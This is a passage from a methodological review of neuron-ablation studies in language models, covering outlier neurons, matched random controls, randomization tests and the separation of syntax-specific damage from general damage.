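Qin and colleagues searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for the smallest set of neurons whose removal raised perplexity at least tenfold. The sets contained between 3 and 45 neurons. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.23 to about 22,400. (The paper's abstract reports a rise of 20 orders of magnitude for this model, but its results give that figure for Gemma-7B.) They also tested three models of about 70 billion parameters on seven benchmarks,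 including mathematics, programming and factual questions, and all the scores fell to zero.

A count-matched control is unlikely to reveal this danger. Suppose that one hidden dimension is an outlier in all 12 layers of GPT-2, which makes 12 destructive units among 9,216. A random draw of 467 misses each of them with a probability of about 94.93%, so it misses all 12 with a probability of

(1 − 0.0507)¹² ≈ 0.54.

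The random set contains none of the 12 outlier units in 54% of draws, exactly one in 34%, and two or more in 12%. A selection rule that picks the outlier dimension in every layer would put all 12 in the targeted set, and almost no random draw would match that.

The chance of missing the outlier is higher still for smaller ablations:

| Share ablated | Chance of missing all 12 units (12 layers) | Chance of missing all 32 units (32 layers) |
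|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 99% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 73% |
| 5.07% | 54% | 19% |

The problem is worse if the damage occurs only when several particular neurons are removed together, as it did in Llama-3.2-1B. A random 5.07% of neurons would include all four neurons in a given set about once in 150,000 draws. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, random ablations of up to 1,000 neurons, averaged over ten draws, raised perplexity only gradually in three models of about 70 billion parameters. Random ablation can therefore do little damage to a model that collapses when it loses three particular neurons.

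Qin and colleagues deny that their neurons are merely "scale outliers". As evidence, they repeated the ablation with activations stored at three levels of numerical precision and got almost the same perplexities each time. This rules out rounding error as the cause of the collapse, but the neurons could still be scale outliers, because very large activations would be large at every level of precision.

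In another experiment, which is better evidence, they ranked the neurons by activation size and ablated up to 1,000 from the top. Perplexity rose more than when they ablated random neurons, but far less than when they ablated their own small sets. Large activations alone do not seem to make a neuron indispensable, so a control matched by activation size might still miss the neurons that cause collapse. They ranked neurons for their own sets by the average change in activation when they added noise to the input, which is closer to a neuron's variability than to its mean activation.

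The study shows that the models Duan and colleagues tested could contain such neurons even if random ablation had a negligible effect. It does not show that they do, because none of its 21 models was GPT-2 or Pythia.

### The dispute over language-selective units

The outlier problem has been raised as an objection to a prominent ablation study by AlKhamissi and colleagues. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all 12 words long, and recorded the value of each hidden dimension after every layer. They ranked the dimensions by Welch's t, ablated the highest-ranking ones in ten models, and tested the models on three language benchmarks, including BLiMP.

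Ablating just 0.125% of the units caused a clear drop in performance. The researchers report a Cohen's d (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.8 for the selected units and 0.1 for the same number of random units, averaged over three draws per model. They conclude that the selected units play a causal role in language processing. In the main text, they describe matching the random units by number but don't mention layer or activation size.

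*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* argues that outliers could explain these results. Selecting neurons by differences in activation tends to pick those with large activations, and setting those to zero would damage the model whether or not they were involved in language. The paper bases this argument on other researchers' findings about outliers and does not report checking whether the selected units include any.

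The argument is incomplete because Welch's t does not depend on scale. If a unit's activations were all 20 times as large, the difference between the two averages and its standard error would both be 20 times as large, so t would stay the same. Consistent with this, the t-test showed no general tendency to pick large or variable units in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' experiment with meaningless labels.

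The outlier explanation could still hold, because the selection rule only has to include large units, not favour them. Sentences differ from strings of non-words in many ways, and an outlier dimension could respond reliably to any of these differences. Each layer also passes its running vector to the next, so a dimension that separates the two conditions in one layer will often separate them in neighbouring layers too. The rule could then select the same outlier in many layers. If an outlier recurred in all 32 layers of a model, the three random draws of 1% would all miss it in every layer about 38% of the time.

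After AlKhamissi and colleagues removed 1% of Llama-3.1-8B's units, the model produced nonsense such as "of An O of An O of". It could have lost its language abilities specifically, or it could have collapsed in general. Testing it on tasks such as arithmetic would not show which. The researchers expect a model without its language units to fail at any task given in words, because it can no longer understand the question.

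The results on hidden dimensions in the bilingual models are weak evidence against the outlier explanation. The same kind of t-test selected these dimensions, though it compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, and ablating them did no more harm than ablating random ones. If the test strongly tended to select outliers that are destructive to ablate, the harm should have been far greater. But the researchers trained these small models from scratch, and the models may not have developed outliers comparable to those in larger ones.

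The objection may be stronger for Duan and colleagues' experiment, because their "correlation", unlike Welch's t, may favour neurons with large activations. Pythia's average perplexity rose by 16,414 points, which is also what one would expect if the selected neurons included a few that the whole model depends on.

### A control that would settle the question

To test the outlier explanation, a researcher needs random neurons that match the selected ones in layer, mean and variance, and that come from the same component:

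1. On text used for neither selection nor testing, record the mean and standard deviation of every neuron's activation.
2. For each selected neuron, list the unselected neurons in the same layer and component with a similar mean and standard deviation, say within 10%.
3. Draw one neuron at random from each list, without using any neuron twice.
4. Ablate the drawn neurons, measure the change in loss, and repeat with new draws.

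Suppose the targeted ablation adds 2 nats, and a control matched only by number of neurons adds 0.1. If a control also matched by layer and size adds 1.9 nats, the layers and sizes of the selected neurons explain nearly all of the original gap. If it adds 0.2, layer and size explain very little, and the evidence that the selected neurons play a role in prediction is much stronger.

Step 2 will fail to find matches for the most extreme outliers. If the selected set includes a dimension 20 times as large as the rest of its layer, no unselected neuron in that layer resembles it. Widening the limits until something matches would pair it with a dissimilar neuron, which matching is meant to prevent. The researcher can instead leave the unmatched neurons intact in both runs, report how many there were, and ablate them separately. If ablating 455 matched neurons added 0.1 nats to the loss and ablating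 the 12 unmatched ones added 1.9, the outlier explanation would be correct.

Mean ablation, which replaces each activation with the neuron's own mean, makes it easier to match random neurons to the selected ones, because their means no longer have to be similar. If the gap in perplexity change between selected and random neurons is wide under zero ablation but vanishes under mean ablation, it probably came from removing the neurons' mean activations.

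Neuron-by-neuron matching still breaks up any pattern across layers. If the selection includes hidden dimension 300 in all 12 layers, the control will probably replace it with a different dimension in each layer. To preserve the pattern, one can write the selected set as a grid with 12 rows for the layers and 768 columns for the hidden dimensions, then shuffle the columns. Each layer keeps the same number of selected neurons as before, and each selected dimension is replaced by one that appears in the same layers. Shuffling does not match activation size, but one can restrict it to columns with similar activation means and variances.

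Matching the control too closely can hide a real effect. A neuron that stores the subject's number may vary a lot because it carries grammatical information. If the control neurons vary just as much because they carry information about the topic, ablating them could raise perplexity more than ablating the selected neurons. The selected neurons would then fail the test even though the model needs them for agreement. Comparing D as well as perplexity is therefore better with matched controls, since losing information about the topic should affect both sentences of a minimal pair about equally. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* addresses the same problem differently, using a control enlarged until ablating it raises perplexity as much as the targeted ablation does.

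Researchers can also publish the means and standard deviations of the selected and random neurons' activations, which would show outliers without a new ablation. If the two sets have similar distributions in every layer, activation size is an unlikely explanation for the perplexity gap. If 10 of the selected neurons have far larger activations than any in the random set, readers can test those first.

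AlKhamissi and colleagues matched their random control by number, *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* by number and layer, and *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* by number and component. None of these three papers describes matching the mean or variance of the activations, and neither do Duan and colleagues, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from the size of the removed activations.

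## Testing whether the gap exceeds chance

Duan and colleagues ran a t-test on the gap between targeted and random ablation in each model. They report t = 43.92 for GPT-2 and t = 70.22 for Pythia, each with 66,999 degrees of freedom. Values this large leave little doubt that the gap holds across sentences. The tests do not measure how often ablating a random set of neurons would do as much harm as ablating the selected set.

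### What the t-test compares

If the test was paired, each sentence contributed one number: its perplexity under targeted ablation minus its perplexity under random ablation. The test divides the average difference d by its standard error:

t = d / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is their number, 67,000, one for each minimal pair in BLiMP. The unit of replication is therefore the sentence pair. A high t means the gap would very probably appear again if someone ablated the same neurons and measured perplexity on new sentences of the same kind.

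But the experiment sampled 67,000 sentences, not 67,000 sets of neurons, and any two sets will differ at least slightly in their effects. Suppose a researcher compares two random sets, one of which raises perplexity by 5 points on average and the other by 8, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 100 points across sentences. With 67,000 sentences, t = 3 / (100/259) ≈ 7.8, which is highly significant, although neither set has anything to do with syntax.

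Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. It means treating many measurements of one unit as if they came from many units. If one school adopts a new reading method and another does not, testing a thousand pupils in each can show that the schools differ, but not that the method caused the difference, because there is only one school of each kind.

The number of sentences also affects t directly. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares targeted and random ablations with paired t-tests over 100 examples. If Duan and colleagues had used 100 sentences and found the same average and spread in GPT-2, t would have been about 1.7, not significant at the 5% level. With 67,000 sentences and that spread, a gap of only 28 points would have been significant.

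### How unevenly the damage fell

Rearranging the formula gives the standard deviation of the differences, again assuming a paired test:

s = d · √n / t

GPT-2: 631 × 258.8 / 43.92 ≈ 3,700 points

Pythia: 16,414 × 258.8 / 70.22 ≈ 60,500 points

Duan and colleagues call the effect of random ablation negligible, so the GPT-2 calculation treats it as zero. Dividing each average by its standard deviation gives standardized effects of about 0.17 and 0.27, which are small by the usual conventions.

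A standard deviation nearly six times the average implies strong skew. If the differences in GPT-2 followed a normal curve, about 16% of them would be below −3,100 points. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the randomly ablated model's perplexity would have to exceed 3,100 on roughly one sentence in six. It is much more likely that most differences were modest and some were very large.

Very different patterns of damage would fit this average and spread. If the rises followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the median rise would be about 106 points. The average and spread would be the same if perplexity had risen by 22,500 points on 2.8% of the sentences and had not changed on the rest.

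Repeating the analysis on the change in loss would help tell these cases apart, because the logarithm reduces the influence of extreme sentences. If every sentence had a perplexity of 100 before the ablation, the standardized effect would rise from 0.17 to about 1 in the log-normal case but stay at 0.17 in the other, because 97.2% of the sentences there would still show no change.

### Ranking the selected set among random sets

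To find out whether the selected set is unusual, a researcher can compare it with many random sets. This is called a randomization test:

1. Choose the test sentences and the rule for drawing random sets, including the properties on which they match the selected set.
2. Ablate the selected set and record the average change in loss.
3. Draw R random sets, ablate each in the same way, and record the change on the same sentences.
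4. Count the random sets whose change is at least as large as that of the selected set. Call this number b.
5. Calculate p = (1 + b) / (R + 1).

The null hypothesis is that the selection rule does no better than choosing neurons at random. If so, the selected set and the R random sets are all equally likely to raise perplexity the most when ablated. With 19 random sets, the selected set would rank first by chance in an average of 1 in 20 experiments, so if it ranks first, p = 1/20 = 0.05.

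A common mistake is to calculate p as b/R instead of (b + 1)/(R + 1). If none of the 19 random sets matched the selected set, this would give p = 0, which wrongly implies that chance could never produce such a result. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this kind of error often in genomics. They calculate that it understates p by about 1/m, where m is the number of random permutations. They add that the same error is common when researchers obtain p-values from other kinds of random simulation.

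The selected set belongs in its own reference distribution because a p-value describes what would happen if the null hypothesis were true, and in that case the selected set comes from the same distribution as the random ones. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) reports an objection from Pesarin and Salmaso that the observed result comes from a different distribution if the null hypothesis is false. Adding one to the count for the selected set does make p too high on average as an estimate of the exact tail probability, especially with few draws. Brainder accepts this bias as the best choice in practice because researchers must then make more draws before they can claim a very small p.

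Here is an invented example with 19 random sets. Ablating the selected set adds 0.62 nats to the loss, and the random sets add the following amounts:

0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.18, 0.31, 0.74

One of the 19 random sets raised perplexity more than the selected set did, so p = (1 + 1) / (19 + 1) = 0.10. The result is therefore not significant at 5%, even though the selected set raised perplexity almost five times as much as the average random set. The random set that raised it by 0.74 might have included an outlier dimension. A researcher who had drawn only one of the 19 sets would have had an 18 in 19 chance of missing that one.

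Some researchers use a z-score instead of a rank. In the example, the random changes have a mean of 0.127 and a standard deviation of 0.162, so the selected set is 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. A normal curve would give p ≈ 0.001, about a hundredth of the rank-based p-value. The normal curve is unreliable here because a few random sets increase perplexity far more than the rest.

A z-score measures how unusual an effect is, so even a small effect can have an extreme z-score. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* ablated all 1,300 units of an Italian LSTM one at a time and scored each effect against the distribution of effects across all units. Removing one unit cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.75 on one kind of sentence, giving a z-score of −27.1. On another kind, removing the same unit lowered accuracy only from 0.98 to 0.95, but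 the z-score was −30.1 because removing other units had hardly any effect.

Ranking that unit would have been uninformative because the researchers picked it out of 1,300 for the damage its removal caused, so it was certain to come first. The rank is informative for syntax-sensitive neurons only if researchers select them without looking at ablation effects, as Duan and colleagues appear to have done.

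### Drawing from all neurons or only the unselected ones

The lottery argument requires the random sets to come from the same pool as the selected set. Excluding the selected neurons from that pool can cause false positives.

Suppose one neuron in GPT-2 is so important that ablating any set containing it does more harm than ablating any set without it. A set selected at random would include this neuron 5.07% of the time. If the random control sets could not include it, the selected set would rank first whenever it contained the neuron, and with 999 control sets p would be 0.001. A result that should occur once in 1,000 experiments would occur at least 50 times. If the control sets could include the neuron, about 51 of the 999 would contain it, and a selected set containing it would usually rank below some of them.

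Allowing random draws to include some of the syntax-sensitive neurons has little effect on the comparison when researchers ablate only 1% or 5% of neurons. They can also use both kinds of draw, calculating p from those that allow overlap and the size of the gap from those that exclude it.

### How many draws are enough

The smallest p that R draws can give is 1/(R + 1), however large the gap is:

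| Random draws | Smallest possible p | Study using this number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | Kryvosheieva and colleagues |
| 5 | 0.17 | *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* |
| 10 | 0.091 | *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* |
| 15 | 0.063 | Jamaa and colleagues |
| 19 | 0.05 | |
| 999 | 0.001 | |

None of these four studies made enough draws for a test of this kind to reach p = 0.05 in a single model. They used the draws mainly to stabilize the control's average.

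Short sentences take less compute to process, so more random sets of neurons can be tested. Testing 999 random sets on all 67,000 grammatical sentences in BLiMP means processing about 67 million sentences, but taking 20 sentences from each of BLiMP's 67 datasets reduces this to about 1.3 million. The smaller sample makes each measurement noisier, which matters little if the noise is small compared with the differences between random sets.

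Testing each grammatical contrast separately requires many more draws. With 67 tests at the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.05/67 ≈ 0.00075, and a p-value that low requires at least 1,339 draws. Phipson and Smyth warn that understated p-values are most harmful when many tests are run. A p-value of zero passes any correction, even if it comes from only four draws. To test syntax as a whole, a researcher can average the changes over all contrasts for each draw and rank only the averages.

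Studies should also publish the result of every draw, or at least the largest. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.3 ± 1.5 on a set of science questions over ten trials with random neurons ablated. The intact model, which involves no random draw, scored 53.4 ± 1.5. The matching margins suggest that both describe uncertainty over the test questions rather than variation among the ten random sets.

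### Replication across models

A study with few random draws per model can still provide strong evidence if it covers several models. For example, if the selected neurons had also been chosen at random, the probability that ablating them would raise perplexity more than ablating any of four random sets, in each of seven models, would be (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested seven models with four random seeds, but the results were probably not uniform across models. In DeepSeek, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 0.76 points, less than the average drop of 1.68 points from random ablation across the seven models. The average drop from ablating the selected units was 7.61 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 14.0 when each model is treated as one replicate. The interval is wide because Gemma and Mistral lost much more accuracy than the other models.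 It includes the average random drop of 1.68, although a proper test would compare the selected and random drops within each model.

Jamaa and colleagues did make such comparisons, using paired t-tests with one pair of values per model, and found no significant extra harm from ablating their selected units. With so few observations, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. To be significant at 5%, the average gap has to be at least 0.67 standard deviations for the 11 language models and at least 1.24 for the 5 models that also process images.

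### Sentences from the same template

Duan and colleagues' t-test treats the 67,000 sentences as independent, but the 1,000 sentences in each BLiMP set share templates. An ablation that makes one sentence hard to predict will tend to make the others in its set hard to predict too, so the thousandth sentence adds much less information than the first.

The standard way to correct for this is to divide the number of sentences by the design effect:

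design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of sentences per set, and ρ is the correlation between the differences for two sentences from the same set. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 999 × 0.1 ≈ 101, so the 67,000 sentences would carry as much information as about 660 independent ones. The t-values would fall to about 4.4 for GPT-2 and 7.0 for Pythia, both still significant. If ρ were 0.5, GPT-2's t-value would fall to about 2.0, on the border of significance. The paper does not report ρ, which could differ considerably depending on whether the differences are measured in perplexity points or in loss.

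A researcher can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole sets:

1. For each of the 67 sets, average the difference in loss between targeted and random ablation.
2. Draw 67 sets at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If this range excludes zero, the gap does not depend on a few grammatical contrasts. Resampling individual sentences would give a much narrower range, because nearly every sample would contain hundreds of sentences from every set.

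Even the 67 sets are not fully independent. Two of them test whether a determiner agrees with its noun, as in "this book", and differ mainly in which of the two words changes. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that these two sets shared 86.05% of their selected units. Resampling BLiMP's 12 broader categories would be more cautious, but 12 is a small sample for estimating a spread.

### Sentences, draws, seeds and models

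Resampling sentences and drawing more random sets address different kinds of variation, and neither shows what would happen in another model.

| Source of variation | What to repeat | What a consistent gap would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | The measurement, on other sets of sentences | The gap is not peculiar to a few constructions |
| Random draws | The random ablation, with new neurons | The selected set is unusually important in this model |
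| Training seeds | The training, selection and both ablations | The result does not depend on one training run |
| Models | The whole test, on other architectures and sizes | The result extends beyond one family of models |

Duan and colleagues had 67,000 sentences but report ablation results for one GPT-2 model and one Pythia model, and the large number of sentences cannot make up for the small number of models. They could have repeated the ablation across seeds, because their analysis of layers used three training seeds of GPT-2 and three of the smaller Pythia-160M. They analysed the ablation with the t-test alone, although elsewhere in the paper they used mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between seeds, layers and grammatical phenomena separately.

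A replication across seeds has to select the neurons again for each seed. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* did this by repeating its search for important units in 20 Italian networks. The 15 bilingual models in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* also come from separate training runs, but differences between them reflect both the training run and the second language.

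## Telling damage to syntax from general damage

Ablating a selected set of neurons can raise perplexity more than ablating any of the random sets, in several models and on many kinds of sentence, even if the selected set has no special connection with syntax. Ablating neurons that are essential to everything the model does would produce the same result.

To find out whether ablation damages syntax specifically, researchers have to compare its effects on different abilities as well as the effects of ablating different neurons. They can compare the selected neurons with a control set whose ablation does equal overall damage, or with neurons selected for a different ability.

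### Neurons selected by the shape of their activations

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (ICLR 2026) uses a control with equal overall damage. Its main experiments cover MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base.

The researchers did not use minimal pairs to select the neurons. They ran each model on Wikipedia articles from a collection called WikiText 2 and recorded each neuron's pre-activation, the number that enters the nonlinear function. They rescaled these values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then measured how far their distribution was from a normal curve, using the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, for two samples of equal size, this is the average gap between them after sorting:

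W = (1/N) · Σ |y₍ᵢ₎ − g₍ᵢ₎|

Here y₍ᵢ₎ is the neuron's i-th smallest value and g₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value in a sample from a normal distribution. A neuron scores about 0 if its values follow a normal distribution, and about 0.54 if it takes only two values, each half the time. The paper calls the highest-scoring neurons Wasserstein neurons.

Wasserstein neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. One of them, in Pythia 1.4B, separates "for" from "the" although its input vectors for the two words are similar. Earlier work had already found that removing these neurons harms a model disproportionately, so a large rise in perplexity was to be expected whether or not they handled grammar.

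Selecting neurons this way has the advantage that BLiMP's sentences cannot influence the choice. But the selected neurons are not syntax-sensitive in Duan and colleagues' sense, and the results do not show how neurons selected with minimal pairs would behave.

### Removing only the negative values

The researchers replaced each selected neuron's pre-activation a with max(a, 0), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The three models use a nonlinear function called SiLU:

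SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This function shrinks negative inputs, turning −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, so later layers can still use the difference between them. Clamping removes this difference by setting both to 0. The Pythia neuron, which uses a similar function, relies heavily on the negative range. In eight of the ten word pairs it separated most strongly, both values were negative.

The paper's claims about grammar apply only to this negative range. Zeroing the positive values instead raised perplexity more, but the paper reports no grammar scores for that ablation. Ablating the neurons completely might therefore do more general damage and look less specific to syntax.

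### A control with equal overall damage

The researchers used two controls. In one, they clamped an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer and averaged the results over ten draws. This had almost no effect on any test, so the comparison could not show whether clamping the selected neurons harmed grammar in particular or just harmed the model more.

To tell damage to syntax from general damage, the researchers used a perplexity-matched control. They ranked the neurons in each layer by Wasserstein distance and clamped the lowest-ranked ones, increasing their share until perplexity on WikiText 2 had risen as much as it did in the targeted ablation. Clamping the top 1% raised perplexity as much as clamping the lowest-ranked 50% or so in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. For Llama, the text gives 35%, but a figure caption and the later experiments give 40%. In Llama, 1% is about 4,600 neurons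 and 40% is about 183,500.

They then tested grammar on BLiMP and on Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE), a set of about 350,000 minimal pairs. TSE covers subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns, and words such as "any" and "ever" that need a negative or similar context. To test other abilities, they used eight multiple-choice benchmarks on science, reading comprehension, common sense and truthfulness. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figure for these eight benchmarks is an average calculated for this report from the paper's scores.

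| Model | Test | Intact | Selected 1% | Perplexity-matched | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | Other tasks | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | Other tasks | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
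| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | Other tasks | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, the targeted ablation lowered TSE accuracy to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The perplexity-matched control raised accuracy slightly, even though it made the model just as bad at predicting Wikipedia text. Perplexity can therefore rise without any loss of grammar. Duan and colleagues measured only perplexity, so their experiment cannot rule out this possibility.

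The other tasks showed the reverse pattern in Llama. The targeted ablation raised the average error by about 4 percentage points, and the perplexity-matched control raised it by about 11. The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the targeted ablation lowered the score by 5.4 points and the control lowered it by 2.3. The same exception occurred in Mistral and Qwen, where the control raised the TruthfulQA score. One possible reason is that a model that loses some facts also loses some misconceptions, but the paper does not test this.

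The fall on BLiMP was much smaller than on TSE, perhaps because BLiMP covers many more kinds of contrast. When the researchers clamped Wasserstein neurons in only four of Llama's layers at a time, the first layers mattered most. The damage on BLiMP was greatest for ellipsis and subject-verb agreement. On TSE, clamping the neurons in the first four layers alone raised the error on words such as "any" by 20%.

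The breakdown by word class also suggests damage to syntax, since the targeted ablation added more loss than the control on words such as determiners and auxiliaries. Nouns and verbs showed no such excess, but their loss may still have risen under both ablations, because the researchers compared the two with each other after subtracting the average difference between them.

### What a double dissociation shows

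The paper describes its results as a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. In a single dissociation, a lesion impairs one ability more than another. For example, a patient with brain damage might fail a grammar test but pass an arithmetic test. The damaged area may serve grammar in particular, or the grammar test may simply be harder, so that any damage affects it first. A double dissociation adds a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who passes the grammar test but fails the arithmetic test. This makes it unlikely that the grammar test is just more sensitive to damage, because then nobody should fail only the arithmetic test.

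Llama and Mistral fit this pattern. Ablating the selected neurons did more harm than the control on grammar, and less on the average of the other tasks. In Qwen, the targeted ablation did more harm on both. It lowered scores on the other tasks by 2.0 points, compared with 1.7 for the control, and did more harm than the control on four of the eight. The paper acknowledges this and notes that the damage in Qwen was still larger on grammar, but that is a single dissociation at best. The paper also presents an average over the three models, which does not show this difference between them.

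The choice of grammar test also matters. In Llama, the targeted ablation lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on BLiMP and 3.9 points on the other tasks. In Qwen, it lowered accuracy by 1.9 and 2.0 points. These figures alone show no more harm to grammar than to performance on the other tasks. Only the comparison with the control or the results on TSE suggest that the ablation harmed grammar more. Points on different tests are not strictly comparable, since guessing scores 50% on BLiMP but only about 25% on a test with four options.

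### Weaknesses of the perplexity-matched control

The control differs from the targeted ablation in size as well as in the neurons' role in grammar. In Llama, it changed about 40 times as many neurons. Suppose that knowledge of science is spread over most of the model's MLP neurons, while grammar depends on fewer. Clamping any 40% of the neurons would then hurt performance on the science questions more than the targeted ablation would, whatever the neurons' Wasserstein distance. The control's poor results on those questions would reflect the number of neurons changed.

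The control neurons were the lowest-ranked in each layer, those whose values were closest to a normal curve, rather than a random sample. Each model had only one such set, so there is no way to tell how much the results would vary with a different one. A better control would use several random sets drawn from the neurons outside the selected 1%, each enlarged until ablating it raised perplexity as much as ablating the selected neurons did.

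Matching on WikiText causes a further problem, because it makes the two halves of the double dissociation depend on each other. Suppose that predicting a Wikipedia article draws on grammar and factual knowledge, and that both ablations raise the average loss by 0.30 nats. If lost grammar accounts for 0.20 of the increase from the targeted ablation, lost knowledge accounts for only 0.10. If lost grammar accounts for 0.05 of the increase from the control, lost knowledge must account for the other 0.25. Because the totals are equal, if the targeted ablation does more damage to grammar, the control must do more damage to something else.

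The loss does not strictly determine the accuracy scores, as the results for Qwen show, so the second half of the dissociation still provides some evidence. But it is weaker evidence than a dissociation between two patients whose injuries nobody had matched.

Matching the two ablations by their rise in loss on Wikipedia text doesn't show how much either one raised the loss on BLiMP's much simpler sentences. Researchers could avoid some of this problem by matching the rise in loss on BLiMP's grammatical sentences instead. Both ablations would then make those sentences equally hard to predict, and the difference between the changes in loss (D) would show which ablation weakened the preference for the correct form more.

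These objections concern how specific the damage was, and they do not undermine the main result for Llama and Mistral. Ablating the selected neurons reduced TSE accuracy by almost 30 points, while a much larger intervention with the same effect on perplexity did not reduce it.

### Cross-ablation: swapping the neurons and the tasks

Another way to test for specificity is cross-ablation. The same rule is used to select one set of neurons for each of two abilities, and each set is then ablated to measure its effect on both abilities. Cross-ablation needs no enlarged control, because the two sets can be the same size.

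Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, applied it to two kinds of grammatical rule. Hierarchical rules, which natural languages follow, group words into phrases. "A woman reads a chapter" follows these rules and "a woman reads chapter a" breaks them. Linear rules depend only on a word's position in the sentence, and no human language is thought to have them. One such rule requires "doesn't" to be the fifth word, so "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" is correct and "a woman reads a chapter doesn't" is incorrect.

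The researchers wrote three grammars of each kind in English, Italian and Japanese, and tested six models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten labelled examples and a new sentence, which the model had to classify as correct or incorrect.

For each grammar, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the answer. The neurons were entries in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Let z be a neuron's activation on the test sentence and z′ its activation on the partner sentence with the opposite answer. The estimate is

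effect ≈ slope · (z′ − z)

where the slope is the rate at which the preference between "yes" and "no" changes with the neuron's activation. They took the 1% of neurons with the largest effects for each grammar and combined these into a hierarchy-sensitive and a linearity-sensitive set. The linearity-sensitive set was about twice as large, so they trimmed it until both sets had the same number of neurons in every layer. They matched a random control in the same way and replaced all ablated activations with the neuron's mean at that position in the prompt.

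This design avoids the problem of comparing neurons selected for their effect on the output with random ones. The neurons in both sets had a large effect on the output, and both tasks required the same kind of answer, so any difference between the sets should come from the kind of rule.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues show the average changes in accuracy only in charts, but they give the results of their significance tests as numbers. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which counts how often a result from one group exceeds a result from another. The p-values fit 18 results per ablation, one for each of the six models and three grammars, so each test involves 18 × 18 = 324 comparisons. On that basis, the share of comparisons in which the hierarchy-sensitive neurons did more harm than the linearity-sensitive ones can be worked out:

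| Task | Hierarchy-sensitive set more harmful | Reported p |
|---|---|---|
| English, hierarchical | 90% | < 0.001 |
| Italian, hierarchical | 80% | < 0.001 |
| Japanese, hierarchical | 76% | 0.01 |
| English, linear | 46% | 0.73 |
| Italian, linear | 40% | 0.33 |
| Japanese, linear | 69% | 0.06 |

If each set of neurons were involved only in its own kind of rule, the first three percentages would be near 100 and the last three near 0. The results on the hierarchical tasks are fairly close to this. On the linear tasks, the effects of ablating the two sets did not differ significantly in any language, and in Japanese, ablating the hierarchy-sensitive neurons tended to do more harm than ablating the linearity-sensitive ones. The paper's main text nevertheless describes the effect as selective in both directions, with exceptions for Japanese and for some of the models.

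In English, ablating the hierarchy-sensitive neurons also lowered accuracy on the linear tasks significantly more than ablating random neurons did. Some of these neurons may be used in both hierarchical and linear tasks, for example to compare the new sentence with the examples.

The linear tasks may also have been too hard to reveal a difference. Averaged over models and grammars, the intact models scored 84% on the English hierarchical tasks but 63% on the linear ones. Guessing gives 50%, so accuracy could fall by only about 13 points on the linear tasks, compared with 34 on the hierarchical tasks. A fairer test would compare two abilities on which the intact model does equally well.

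A follow-up experiment replaced the English words with invented ones, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle". Removing the hierarchy-sensitive neurons selected on real English still harmed performance on the hierarchical version significantly more than removing the linearity-sensitive neurons (p = 0.004). If the hierarchy-sensitive neurons mainly stored the meanings of particular words, removing them should have had little effect here. The difference on the linear version was again not significant (p = 0.41).

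The experiment's only task was judging sentences, so it distinguishes between two kinds of grammar but not between grammar and everything else. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The same design could compare syntax-sensitive neurons with neurons sensitive to meaning. Researchers could select the second set using pairs such as "The boy ate the sandwich" and "The sandwich ate the boy", which are both grammatical but differ in plausibility. They would use the same selection rule and the same number of neurons per layer, then ablate each set and measure the model's preferences for grammatical sentences and for plausible ones. If ablating the syntax-sensitive set weakened both preferences as much as ablating the other set did, its large effect on perplexity would be little evidence of damage specific to syntax.

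### A case where the selected neurons did no special harm

Comparing two conditions does not always find units that matter for the task. Jamaa and colleagues used Welch's t-test to select units for reasoning about beliefs and for mathematics in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

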